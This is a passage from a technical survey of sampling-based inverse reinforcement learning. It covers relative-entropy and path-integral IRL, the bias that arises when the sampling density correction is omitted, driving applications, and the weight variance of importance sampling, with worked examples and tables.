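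The choice of baseline also affects the learned reward. In the one-feature example without a threshold, the same demonstrations give a weight for going to A of 2.20 with a uniform baseline, 4.39 with the mostly-B baseline, and zero with a baseline that already goes to A 90 per cent of the time. The reward accounts only for the part of the expert's behaviour that the baseline does not already produce. A designer who uses a competent existing controller as U might obtain a reward that omits whatever the controller does well. That reward alone would not lead a planner to reproduce those parts of the behaviour.

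Some descriptions of the method treat the baseline policy and the sampling policy as the same. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says the learner samples trajectories from the baseline policy, and describes guided cost learning as replacing an uninformed baseline with one that policy optimisation keeps updating. But guided cost learning updates the sampling policy, and the model it fits has no baseline policy, so retraining the sampling policy does not change the target.

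### Maximum-entropy IRL as a special case

Snoswell and colleagues show that maximum-entropy and relative-entropy IRL solve the same KL problem with different reference distributions. The reference is D(τ), the contribution of the dynamics alone, for maximum-entropy IRL and D(τ)U(τ) for relative-entropy IRL. A uniform baseline over |A| actions gives every trajectory of T steps the same factor, U(τ) = |A|⁻ᵀ. This factor cancels between the numerator of P and its partition function, leaving the maximum-entropy model.

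The cancellation fails if trajectories can have different lengths. With four actions, a uniform baseline gives a three-step action sequence a probability of 1/64 and a five-step sequence a probability of 1/1024. Relative-entropy IRL therefore weights the shorter trajectory 16 times as heavily before accounting for reward. This has the same effect as subtracting ln 4 ≈ 1.39 from the reward at every step. If there is no discounting, the learner can offset this subtraction by giving a higher weight to a feature that equals one at every step.

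The connection also provides a sampled version of maximum-entropy IRL. Snoswell and colleagues replace U(τ) with 1 in the estimator, so the weight becomes exp(R(τ))/π(τ). They warn that the result may be biased towards shorter demonstrations because these get larger weights. Whether they do seems to depend on the rewards. Under a uniform sampler, π(τ) shrinks with every step, so 1/π(τ) is larger for longer trajectories. Shorter ones get larger weights only if each additional step lowers R(τ) enough to outweigh this.

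Their derivation also gives the form P(τ) ∝ D(τ) exp(R(τ)) a firmer basis for random dynamics, because the form follows exactly from the KL problem, whereas the 2008 paper reached it by a heuristic argument. The lottery problem remains, though, because the objective penalizes departures from the true dynamics but does not forbid them. In the lottery, raising the ticket's chance of winning from 10 to 94 per cent adds 1.96 to the relative entropy and increases the average payment from 0.5 to 4.71. Subtracting 1.96 from 4.71 gives about 2.76, the score that the trajectory-level model gave the ticket.

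### The racetrack and the gridworld

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, of which the racetrack and the gridworld were small enough to check against a known reward. For these they compared it with three alternatives:

- Maximum-entropy IRL with a transition model learned from uniformly sampled trajectories.
- A model-free version of maximum-margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives. It ran a reinforcement learning algorithm called SARSA at every update.
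- A nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the expert's action in the closest demonstrated states and learns no reward.

They judged a learned reward by computing its optimal policy with the true transition probabilities and measuring how well that policy did under the true reward, rather than by the size of the learned reward's weights. Computing the policy this way prevents a poor reinforcement learning run from making a good reward look bad.

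The racetrack had five actions and 5,100 states, each combining a position with one of 25 velocities. An attempt to speed up or slow down worked 90 per cent of the time at low velocity but 20 per cent at high velocity. A move off the track left the car where it was and cut its speed to zero. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line, −1 for each attempted move off the track and 0 otherwise. The expert provided ten demonstrations of 40 steps each, and the reward features were the finish line, going off the track, and a constant.

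Relative-entropy IRL and model-based maximum-entropy IRL both learned rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. The experimenters helped the model-based method considerably by giving it the possible next states, so it had to learn only the success probabilities. Maximum-margin planning did worse because SARSA needed many more trajectories than it got. The classifier reached an optimal policy after 100 demonstrations, but all its data came from the expert, so its curve is not directly comparable to the others.

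The experimenters do not list the thresholds they used. With ten demonstrations, 40 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's formula gives a threshold of about 13 for a feature that is either 0 or 1. If the race ends at the finish line, the finish-line feature can total at most 1, so this threshold would have left it with no weight. The thresholds they used must have been much tighter.

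The gridworld had 50 × 50 cells and four compass directions. A move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random adjacent cell. The goal in the upper-right corner gave a reward of 1, and each remaining cell had a one-in-three chance of carrying a penalty of −1. Each run started in a random cell, and the expert gave ten demonstrations of 100 steps.

Boularias and colleagues report that, in this experiment, relative-entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the expert's from just ten uniformly sampled trajectories. The model-based method did not learn the high reward at the goal, so its policies had an average return of zero. The researchers attribute this failure mainly to the random starting cells, which spread the samples over the whole grid and left the transition model inaccurate. The result is good evidence that a poor transition model can ruin the learned reward,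 but weaker evidence about exact maximum-entropy IRL, which would have had the true transitions.

The sampling policy π was uniform in both tasks, but the published paper does not specify the baseline policy U. In another version of their abstract, Boularias and colleagues write "uniform policy" where the published one has "baseline policy", which suggests that U was also uniform. If so, U/π was 1 for every sample, and the experiments did not test the correction for a mismatch between baseline and sampler.

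### Ball-in-a-cup

In the third task, a ball hangs on a string below a small cup, and the player has to move the cup so that the ball swings up and lands inside. The states are the positions and velocities of the ball and the cup, and the actions are accelerations of the cup, so both are continuous. Boularias and colleagues compared relative-entropy IRL only with maximum-margin planning and left out the model-based method because no model describes this system accurately.

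They recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and filtered them to fit their simulator. Ten successful movements served as demonstrations. The reward had 29 features, including the distance and angle between ball and cup, the squares of positions and velocities, and a yes-or-no feature for whether the ball was in the cup. Each feature had a separate weight in each of ten overlapping time windows of the movement, for a total of 290 weights.

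No one knows the true reward for this game, so the team counted how often the ball landed in the cup. For each learned reward, a policy search started from one of the seven remaining human movements, which the team had altered slightly so that the ball just missed. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, relative-entropy IRL averaged a 100 per cent success rate over three runs. Maximum-margin planning needed more samples.

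This was a fairly easy test of the reward. The search started next to a successful movement, so the reward only had to be accurate near that movement. The team used local search because a global search was infeasible in so large a space. One of the features also coincides with the measure of success, although that feature alone would give the search no information about how to improve a near miss.

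### Why uniform sampling was enough

Uniform sampling worked on the racetrack even though five actions over 40 steps give about 10²⁸ action sequences. Boularias and colleagues do not analyse why, so the explanation here is inferred from the design of the experiments.

With a linear reward, the learner needs the model's average of each feature rather than the value of each trajectory. On the racetrack there are three features, and the demonstrations already provide the expert's averages. If no sample reaches the finish line, the sampled average of the finish-line feature is zero. The subgradient for its weight is then f̃ᵢ − εᵢ at every update, which is the expert's average minus the threshold. If this is positive, the weight keeps rising, so it has the right sign but the wrong size. More generally, the weights settle at finite values only if some reweighting of the samples brings every feature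 average within its threshold of the expert's.

An inflated weight for the finish line would barely affect the results of the racetrack evaluation. Going off the track stops the car, so a driver who cares only about finishing soon will mostly stay on the track anyway. Many rewards with the right signs therefore lead to nearly the same optimal policy.

In the gridworld, ten samples can't have given a good estimate of the partition function. A random walk of 100 steps typically ends about ten cells from its start, so few of the walks can have come near the goal. The ten walks did contain about a thousand steps, roughly a third of them on penalty cells. If one feature marks all penalty cells, that is enough to show that the expert avoids them more than chance would predict. The experimenters do not describe the features for this task, but if each cell had its own weight, ten walks would have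 left most of the grid unsampled.

As the reward weights approach the true reward, the averages depend on fewer samples. A walk with ten fewer penalties than another gets up to e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times its importance weight, so one or two of the ten walks would dominate the averages. The good result probably came from the early updates, when the importance weights were still even, and from a test that did not depend on the size of the reward.

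The ball-in-a-cup experiment is harder to interpret because the experimenters do not say which policy generated the samples. Random accelerations would almost never land the ball in the cup. The samples might have been close to the human movements, or they might have been mostly failures that were still enough to determine the signs of the important reward weights.

These results may not hold for a neural-network reward, because it can raise the score of a small region without affecting anything else. They also may not hold over long horizons, because the weights become more uneven. Finn and colleagues later found that the method performed much worse on a physical PR2 robot.

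### Later uses

*Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies relative-entropy IRL to people moving around in homes fitted with sensors. Each trajectory covers one day, from midnight to midnight. The researchers chose the method because indoor movement is very hard to model explicitly. They wanted to describe routines and compare groups of people rather than learn a policy that imitates the residents, and a linear reward suits this aim because each weight belongs to a named feature. But an observer can't run a sampling policy in someone else's home, so in applications of this kind the sampled alternatives and their probabilities have to come from an assumed model of movement. If that model allows paths that no resident could take, the learned reward will partly reflect the error.

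Direct applications of the method seem to be rare in papers from 2025 and 2026. Related work still estimates averages from samples but does not draw them from a fixed baseline policy. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* samples from the control policy inside the learning loop. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches feature averages estimated from samples, as Boularias and colleagues did, but alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

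## Path-integral IRL: sampling near the demonstrations without a density correction

Ten random walks were enough to learn a linear reward in a gridworld, but random joint torques will almost never make a robot arm pick up a cup. Path-integral IRL therefore samples close to the demonstrations, so most samples are plausible attempts at the task. It also drops the density correction and weights each trajectory by exp(R(τ)) alone. That weight comes from path-integral control, a branch of stochastic optimal control, where it is correct only for some ways of drawing trajectories.

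### Noise and control in the same channel

In 2011 Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, applied the path-integral model to the inverse problem. They consider systems of the form

ẋ = m(x) + G(x)(u + ε)

Here m(x) is the drift of the state without control, u is the control, and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The matrix G(x) turns both control and noise into changes of state. These dynamics are control-affine, meaning that the control enters linearly, although the drift may be nonlinear. The cost of a trajectory consists of a state cost, which depends on the states visited, and a quadratic control cost of ½uᵀBu per unit of time.

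The model then ties the noise to the control cost by assuming Σ = λB⁻¹ for some constant λ. With one control and λ = 1, a noise variance of 4 requires B = 0.25, and a noise variance of 0.5 requires B = 2. Noisier controls therefore have a lower control cost. Aghasadeghi and Bretl justify this by arguing that a system needs more authority over its noisier controls. That may often be sensible, but no physical law requires a motor's control cost to be inversely proportional to its noise variance.

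What the assumption buys is a link to relative entropy. Let P₀ be the distribution over trajectories with the control switched off, and P the distribution under some controller. For Gaussian noise, KL(P ‖ P₀) is the expected total of ½uᵀΣ⁻¹u. Since Σ⁻¹ = B/λ, this equals the expected control cost divided by λ. The best controller therefore minimises

(expected state cost) + λ · KL(P ‖ P₀)

and the solution has the same form as in relative-entropy IRL, with the uncontrolled system as the baseline:

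P*(τ) = P₀(τ) exp(−H(τ)/λ) / Z

where H(τ) is the total state cost of the trajectory.

The lottery problem disappears in path-integral systems because the agent can push the state anywhere the noise might have carried it. A lottery ticket holder has no such control over the draw. Maximum-entropy IRL treats the agent as able to make an outcome more likely in exchange for a penalty equal to the log of the increase in probability, and in a continuous-time path-integral system the control cost is exactly that penalty.

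*PI²* (policy improvement with path integrals) uses the same model to find a controller for a known cost. As *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it, the algorithm runs the current policy several times. At each time step, it adds up the remaining cost S of each run and gives the run a probability proportional to exp(−S/η), where η is a temperature. It then shifts the policy towards the more probable runs. Because the runs come from the current policy q, this moves the policy towards q·exp(−S/η). The factor q is acceptable when improving a policy, since the update should start from the current policy, but it is an error in an estimate of Z.

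### A softmax over a finite list

With Gaussian noise and a constant G, P₀(τ) is proportional to exp(−E(τ)/λ), where E(τ) is the control cost of steering along τ with no help from the noise. The optimal distribution is then proportional to exp(−S(τ)/λ), with S(τ) = H(τ) + E(τ). Aghasadeghi and Bretl replace the space of all trajectories with a list of K of them, which includes the demonstrations, and write

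P(τ) = exp(−S(τ)/λ) / Σₖ exp(−S(τₖ)/λ)

This is a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Every trajectory on the list counts once, however it got there. The cost S is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner looks for the weights in four steps:

1. Fit the weights to the current list. For each feature, add to its weight the logarithm of the model's average divided by the demonstrations' average, and repeat until the two agree. A feature that is too common under the model thereby becomes more costly.
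2. Use PI² to find the cheapest trajectory under the fitted cost.
3. Add that trajectory to the list.
4. Stop when the cost gap between the demonstration and its cheapest rival on the list has almost stopped changing. Otherwise return to step 1.

Aghasadeghi and Bretl tried this on a simulated point mass that moves across a plane from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They used one demonstration, which was optimal for the true cost, and 50 rollouts around it. They gave the learner the terminal and control costs. The unknown part of the cost had six features, each a sum of many randomly placed Gaussian bumps. Over successive rounds, the true cost of the best candidate on the list got closer to that of the demonstration. They call these results preliminary and leave a comparison with other IRL methods to future work.

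Step 3 fixes a weakness of fixed samples. When four uniform draws missed the best trajectory in the toy problem, nothing limited its reward. A planner that searches for the highest-reward trajectory would find τ₁ and add it to the list after one round. But the added trajectories come from an optimiser, so they have no sampling density to correct for, and late in training the optimiser probably returns near-copies of one trajectory. Twenty near-copies contribute as much to the sum as a single trajectory with ln 20 ≈ 3.0 more reward, and the fit then lowers the reward in that region to compensate.

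### Smooth perturbations of each demonstration

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) applied path-integral IRL to robot arms in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*. Their algorithm assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning better than nearby trajectories. An L1 penalty, like the one the thresholds produce in relative-entropy IRL, removes unhelpful features. They learned one cost function for choosing among the many joint positions that put a hand in the same place, and another for planning whole grasping and manipulation movements. They report better results than previous algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

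Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, spell out how the algorithm works. They used it to predict how a person will reach for an object while sharing a workspace with someone else. Their trajectories consist of 23 joint angles at 100 points in time, or 2,300 numbers. Around each demonstration τ_d, the sampler draws trajectories from a Gaussian:

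q(τ) ∝ exp(−(summed squared accelerations of τ − τ_d) / 2σ)

Smooth departures from the demonstration are therefore common and jerky ones rare. The learner then chooses the cost weights that maximise the sum, over all demonstrations, of

log [exp(−c(τ_d)) / Σ exp(−c(τₛ))]

where the inner sum runs over the samples around that demonstration. There is no factor of 1/q.

Since the denominator contains only samples, the ratio can exceed one. If some weighted combination of features gives a demonstration a lower cost than all its samples, scaling up those weights keeps improving that demonstration's term. In the softmax of Aghasadeghi and Bretl, the denominator also includes the demonstration, so its probability cannot exceed one.

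Mainprice and colleagues describe the fixed sampler as a prior on the kinematics of the motion and contrast it with the importance sampling that other methods typically use. The logarithm of the sampler's density q is quadratic in the accelerations, and so is a smoothness feature in the cost function. Without a density correction, the weight on that feature leaves out the smoothness that the sampler already supplies. Their planner, a version of the trajectory optimiser STOMP, draws random deviations from the same smooth family, so some of the missing smoothness probably returns at prediction time. A different planner given the same learned cost might produce jerkier movements than people do.

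They could have included the correction, because the formula gives q up to a constant. A likely reason for leaving it out is that it varies too much between samples. For a Gaussian in 2,300 dimensions, log q has a standard deviation of about √(2300/2) ≈ 34 across draws, so the corrections of two ordinary samples can easily differ by a factor of e³⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴. Unless the learned cost cancels most of this variation, one sample would receive almost all the weight. Omitting the correction keeps the weights manageable but biases the learned cost.

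Local samples also limit what can be learned. Mainprice and colleagues discard every sample that hits an obstacle or the other person, so the fit has little evidence about the cost of a collision. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson met a similar limit in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, where they wanted to learn which soft objects, such as organs, an expert avoids pressing when inserting a probe. The method can't assign a meaningful sensitivity value to an object that neither the demonstrations nor the samples around them touch, so they designed a procedure that asks the expert for demonstrations between particular pairs of objects. Their version keeps the local sampling of path-integral IRL but minimises the ratio of each demonstration's cost to the summed cost of its samples. This ratio has no exponentials, so the method no longer estimates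 a partition function.

### What the missing density does to the reward

Without the density correction, the average of exp(R) over the samples converges to Σ q(τ) exp(R(τ)) instead of Z. The learner then maximises

(1/N) Σ R(τᵢ) − log Σ q(τ) exp(R(τ))

Now add the average of log q(τᵢ) over the demonstrations. It does not depend on the reward, so the best reward stays the same, but the expression becomes the log-likelihood of another model:

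p̂(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Σ q(τ′) exp(R(τ′))

The learner is looking for the reward that makes q(τ)exp(R(τ)) match the demonstrations. Suppose the expert really follows exp(R*(τ))/Z and the reward is flexible enough to fit any pattern. With plenty of data, the result is

R(τ) = R*(τ) − log q(τ) + constant

The learned reward contains an extra −log q term, so it is too high for trajectories that the sampler rarely draws and too low for those it draws often. More samples do not help, because the average converges to the wrong quantity. Finn and colleagues call the resulting likelihood estimate inconsistent and confirmed the failure on a point mass with a known distribution.

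In the toy problem, suppose many demonstrations follow the true rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The "mostly A" sampler is the earlier mostly-B policy with A and B swapped. Adding the same constant to all rewards changes nothing, so the table sets the reward of τ₄ to zero.

| Sampler | Learned R(τ₁) | Learned R(τ₂) | Learned R(τ₃) | Learned R(τ₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
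| Mostly B | 5.20 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly A | 0.80 | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mostly-A sampler, a planner still chooses τ₁. But if something blocks τ₁, the planner goes to B, while the expert would take τ₂. The last row is the ideal sampler from the discussion of variance. Without the correction, the learner learns nothing from its samples.

A continuous example shows how the error depends on the width of the sampler. Let x be the deviation from the best path, with a true cost of x²/2. The expert's deviations then follow a Gaussian with variance 1. The learner fits a cost of θx²/2 to uncorrected samples from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². The fitted model multiplies exp(−x²/2s²) by exp(−θx²/2), and it matches the expert's variance when 1/s² + θ = 1. So

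θ = 1 − 1/s²

For s² = 4 the fitted coefficient is 0.75 instead of 1, and when the samples match the demonstrations it is 0.

Mainprice and colleagues use a separate sampler around each demonstration, which changes the answer. For a demonstration at μ, the average of exp(−θx²/2) over a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s² is

(1 + θs²)^(−1/2) · exp(−θμ² / (2(1 + θs²)))

Maximising the objective over many demonstrations gives θ = (s² − 2 + √(s⁴ + 4)) / 2s².

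| Sampling variance s² | Fitted θ, one sampler centred on the best path | Fitted θ, a sampler around each demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If a single sampler is narrower than the demonstrations, the coefficient changes sign and the learned cost rewards deviation. Sampling around each demonstration avoids this, but the coefficient still falls towards one half as the perturbations shrink. At least in this one-dimensional case, the local version of the method is therefore considerably safer than the general formula suggests.

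Omitting the density correction usually shrinks some coefficients more than others, because a sampler seldom has the same relative width in every direction. This can change which trajectory a planner chooses, whereas shrinking every coefficient by the same factor would not. If deviations in lane position and speed both have a true coefficient of 1, a sampler with a variance of 4 for lane position and 1.25 for speed gives coefficients of 0.75 and 0.20. Lane position then appears almost four times as important as speed, purely because of how the samples were spread.

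### When the correction is unnecessary

If the sampler is uniform, q is constant and cancels. But in continuous problems, uniformity depends on the coordinates. A planner that spaces final speeds evenly between 0 and 20 metres per second puts half its samples below 10, while one that spaces kinetic energy evenly over the same range puts only a quarter there. Whether the samples count as uniform depends on the coordinates in which we choose to make equally rewarding trajectories equally likely.

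Samples from the uncontrolled noisy system need no correction either, if the weight contains only the state cost. In the path-integral model, Z is the average of exp(−H(τ)/λ) over trajectories from P₀. Using the full path cost S with these samples would count the control cost twice, once in how often each trajectory appears and again in its weight. However, an uncontrolled arm seldom does anything useful. Aghasadeghi and Bretl sampled rollouts around the demonstration, so neither the state cost nor the full path cost gives them the right weight.

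Rollouts from a controlled system can replace uncontrolled ones if their weights include P₀(τ)/q(τ). For a single control with noise variance σ², this ratio contributes a factor of

exp(−(2uε + u²) / 2σ²)

for each time step of unit length. The drift m(x) cancels, much as the transition probabilities did before. A robot that adds its own exploration noise can record both u and ε, so it can compute the factor without a model of the dynamics.

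A designer can also choose q(τ)exp(R(τ)) as the model. This is relative-entropy IRL with the same policy as baseline and sampler, and q can then fairly be called a prior. But the reward must always be used together with q, because predictions made from R alone, or by a planner with a different sampler, no longer represent the fitted behaviour.

### Planner-generated trajectories in driving

A self-driving car's motion planner already generates many plausible trajectories and executes the best one. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) used such a planner at Volkswagen to learn its 12 reward weights, which engineers otherwise tune by hand. They call the method path integral maximum entropy IRL.

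In every planning cycle, the planner samples acceleration and steering profiles that the vehicle can follow and chains them into trajectories. To limit their number, it prunes redundant states that have a low value under the current reward. About 4,000 trajectories remain on average. The trajectory closest to what the human driver did serves as the demonstration, and Z is the unweighted sum of exp(R(τ)) over the remaining trajectories.

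This only loosely resembles Markov chain Monte Carlo, to which Rosbach and colleagues compare it. A Markov chain visits trajectories in proportion to p, whereas the planner's sampling rules and pruning determine how densely it covers each manoeuvre. Suppose a set contains 3,600 trajectories that stay in the lane and 400 that change lanes, and the driver stays in the lane nine times out of ten. The uncorrected fit can explain this with the same reward for both manoeuvres, because nine-tenths of the set already stays in the lane. Drawing from the softmax would reproduce the driver's behaviour, but the planner executes the trajectory with the highest reward, and this reward does not favour staying in the lane.

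They recorded human driving with a prototype vehicle in static surroundings, then tested the learned rewards by replaying separate stretches of road. They measured the distance between the planner's chosen trajectory and the human's. Training from a random reward reduced the mean distance by 73 per cent on straight segments and 43 per cent on curves. Training from an engineer's hand-tuned reward reduced it by 22 and 4 per cent. The method is evidently useful for tuning, though it improved only slightly on the engineer's reward on curves. The test does not show how much of the sampler's density the reward absorbed, because the same planner generated the candidates in training and testing. An engineer who later changed the sampling or pruning rules would have reason to recheck the reward.

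In a follow-up, *Planning on the fast lane*, Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict suitable reward weights for each traffic situation from the planner's trajectories. They found that trajectories no human would drive distort the network's representation of the situation, so they added an attention mechanism that concentrates on the human-like ones. This filters the network's input, but the partition function is still an unweighted sum over the planner's set of trajectories.

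### Re-balancing samples across feature space

In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) recognised that an uneven sample set biases the probabilities. Their sampler first finds collision-free paths and smooths them so that a car can follow them. It then adds a time-optimal speed profile and variations around it. Where two cars meet, it generates these profiles separately for yielding and for going first. Before training, they divide the space of feature values into bins and resample so that each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. Z is again the plain sum of exp(R(τ)), now over the resampled set.

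Wu and colleagues used data from INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic. For free driving through a roundabout, they trained on 80 trajectories and tested on 33. For merging, they trained on 150 pairs of interacting cars and tested on 83. The reward had four features in free driving (speed, longitudinal acceleration, lateral acceleration, and jerk) and two more for merging, both based on the distance to the other car. The baselines were the Laplace approximation, guided cost learning, and a method that approximates Z with the single best trajectory.

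| Method | Error, free driving (m) | Error, merging (m) | Error, free driving on a new road (m) | Training time, free driving (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-balanced samples | 0.21 | 0.066 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 60 |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 1,800 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 1.53 | 46.70 | 40 |

The errors are mean distances between predicted and actual trajectories. In free driving, the re-balanced method is only slightly more accurate than the Laplace approximation, but it trains ten times faster because it generates its samples once. The poor result of guided cost learning is weak evidence about its estimate of Z, because it had to learn a neural-network reward from raw trajectories while the other methods received hand-picked features. Wu and colleagues also suspect that it had too little data.

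The re-balanced method also gave the test trajectories the highest likelihood, but Wu and colleagues computed every method's likelihood over samples from their own sampler, which favours a reward fitted to such samples.

They also trained their method without re-balancing, which is the more relevant comparison here. In free driving, re-balancing cut the error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres and raised the log-likelihood from −259 to −239. In merging, it raised the log-likelihood from −557 to −516, but the error rose from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, well within the spread between trajectories. Re-balancing seems to improve the probabilities more reliably than the predicted paths.

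Equalising the bins is not the same as dividing by q(τ). For a linear reward, the partition function can group trajectories by their features:

Z = Σ n(f) exp(θ·f)

where n(f) is the number of trajectories with feature totals f. Dividing by q(τ) removes the sampler's preferences and keeps n(f). Equal bins remove both, so each region of feature space counts the same, however many trajectories it contains. If two of the three equally good routes from A to B had nearly identical features and shared a bin, the re-balanced model would bring back the split of a half and two quarters that Ziebart and colleagues criticised in the action-by-action model.

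The split may be an advantage when modelling human drivers. A planner can produce a hundred variants of yielding that differ by centimetres, but these hardly make a driver more likely to yield. Re-balancing is therefore a reasonable model of how people choose between distinct options, though the result depends on the features and the bin size. Re-balancing also becomes harder with more features, since six features with ten bins each make a million bins.

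*HAD-Gen* (2025), which models different driving styles for traffic simulation, still uses planner-generated sets. It approximates Z with a limited number of trajectories that start from the same state as the human one. A planner builds them from polynomials in Frenet coordinates, which measure distance along the road and sideways from it. The method compares the features of the human trajectory with those of the generated ones, apparently without a density correction. If the planner spaces the end points of its polynomials evenly, this amounts to assuming that all end points are equally likely before the reward is applied. If it places more of them near the lane centre, the learned reward will understate how much drivers care about staying there.

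Outside driving, *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* generates trajectories in a way that indicates how much each one should contribute to Z, so the learner does not have to keep them all and needs less computation.

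## How weight variance and missing trajectories distort the estimate

Even with the density correction, a single sampled trajectory can outweigh all the others combined. The error in the learned reward depends on how uneven the weights are and on whether the samples include the trajectories that contribute most to Z.

### What a weighted sample is worth

The relative variance of the weights is Var(w)/Z², the variance of a single weight divided by the square of its mean. It determines the effective sample size:

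M_eff = M / (1 + Var(w)/Z²)

The effective sample size is roughly the number of draws from the model p that would be as informative as M weighted draws from q. In practice, the learner estimates it from the normalised weights as 1/Σ w̃ⱼ², which equals M if the weights are all equal and 1 if one sample has all the weight.

In the toy problem under uniform sampling, the average squared weight is 1,651 and Z² is 615. The denominator of the formula is therefore 2.68, and 100 draws give an effective sample size of about 37. With 100 draws, the relative error of Ẑ has a standard deviation of 13 per cent.

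Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, point out that the formula for effective sample size ignores which quantity the weighted average estimates, and that this may introduce a substantial error. It does in the toy problem, where, in large samples, 100 uniform draws estimate the model's probability of τ₁ as accurately as about 114 draws from p, because p produces τ₁ more often than is ideal for this estimate. Effective sample size therefore describes the error in Z well but is only a rough guide to the error in the gradient.

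### Growth with the horizon

A trajectory's weight is a product of one factor per step, so small mismatches compound. Suppose that under the model each step of a trajectory is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, while the sampler uses the standard deviation s. The relative second moment, which is one plus the relative variance, is then

s² / (σ√(2s² − σ²))

for a single step. For independent steps these factors multiply. If s² is at most σ²/2, the second moment is infinite, because the sampler so rarely produces large deviations that their weights grow faster than their frequency shrinks.

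The table compares this quantity with exp(KL(p‖q)), another measure of the necessary sample size. For one step, KL(p‖q) is ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − 1/2.

| Steps | Second moment, s = 2σ | exp(KL), s = 2σ | Second moment, s = 0.7σ | exp(KL), s = 0.7σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.37 | infinite | 1.18 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | infinite | 5.1 |
| 50 | 9.5 × 10⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁶ | infinite | 3,600 |

With the wide sampler, 1,000 trajectories of ten steps have an effective sample size of about 16. At 50 steps, the formula gives an effective sample size of one millionth. The effective sample size estimated from the weights can't fall below one, so at that length it no longer shows how severe the weight variance is.

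Each step of a real robot's trajectory also contains several numbers. Seven joints over 50 steps make 350 numbers, and exp(KL) for the wide sampler is then about 10⁴⁸. To keep exp(KL) below 1,000, the sampler's standard deviation could exceed the target's by at most 16 per cent in each of the 350 numbers, even if all the means were right. *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2021) shows the resulting collapse in a simulation. From 100 dimensions upwards, the two largest weights made up almost all of the total, however many samples the experimenters drew.

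Long horizons do not always require exponentially many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, consider paths that cross an n × n grid by moving only up or right. The target makes all such paths equally likely. The sampler flips a fair coin at each step until it hits the far edge, after which the rest of the path is forced. The number of samples needed grows only as √n because the sampler's choices differ from the target mainly near the edge, whereas exponential growth comes from a mismatch that recurs at every step.

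### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that about exp(KL(p‖q)) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that log(p/q) varies little between trajectories drawn from p. For example, if p is q restricted to a region that has probability 1/1,000 under q, then KL(p‖q) is ln 1,000, and it takes about 1,000 draws from q to hit that region once.

Sample sizes based on the relative variance are usually larger than those based on the KL divergence. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, the variance depends heavily on rare, very large weights, while the KL divergence averages their logarithm and so dampens them. exp(KL) can never exceed the relative second moment, and the gap between the two has no upper limit. The sampler with s = 0.7σ has infinite variance in the table, yet over 50 steps it needs far fewer samples than the wide one.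 The figure of 3,600 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem leaves a margin that depends on the spread of log(p/q). One standard deviation of log(p/q) corresponds to a factor of about 180 for the s = 0.7σ sampler and about 40 for the wide one.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, removed this margin. They show that, over a sequence of increasingly hard problems with a growing number of samples, the relative error of the estimate vanishes if and only if the ratio p(τ)/q(τ), at a trajectory drawn from p, becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. They apply this result to the probabilities of rare events, but their estimate divided by the true value is an average of density ratios, as Ẑ/Z is.

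With too few samples, the gradient can be wrong while looking precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a self-normalised estimate then assigns a probability of exactly one to certain sets of trajectories that are unlikely under p. Suppose the wide sampler draws 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps. Under the model, the squared deviations along a trajectory add up to 50σ² on average, and only 12 per cent of trajectories exceed 62σ². In at least 98 per cent of sample sets, all 1,000 samples exceed 62σ². The lowest total is typically just under 100σ². No set of weights can bring the average down to 50σ², so the learner greatly overestimates how erratic the model's behaviour is.

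### The estimate of log Z is too low on average

The likelihood contains log Z, and even when Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, log Ẑ is a biased estimate of log Z. The logarithm is concave, so overestimating Z raises log Ẑ by less than underestimating Z by the same amount lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z.

The size of the bias follows from a short expansion. Let δ = (Ẑ − Z)/Z be the relative error. For small δ,

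log Ẑ = log Z + log(1 + δ) ≈ log Z + δ − δ²/2

The average of δ is zero, and the average of δ² is Var(w)/(MZ²). Therefore

(average of log Ẑ) ≈ log Z − Var(w)/(2MZ²)

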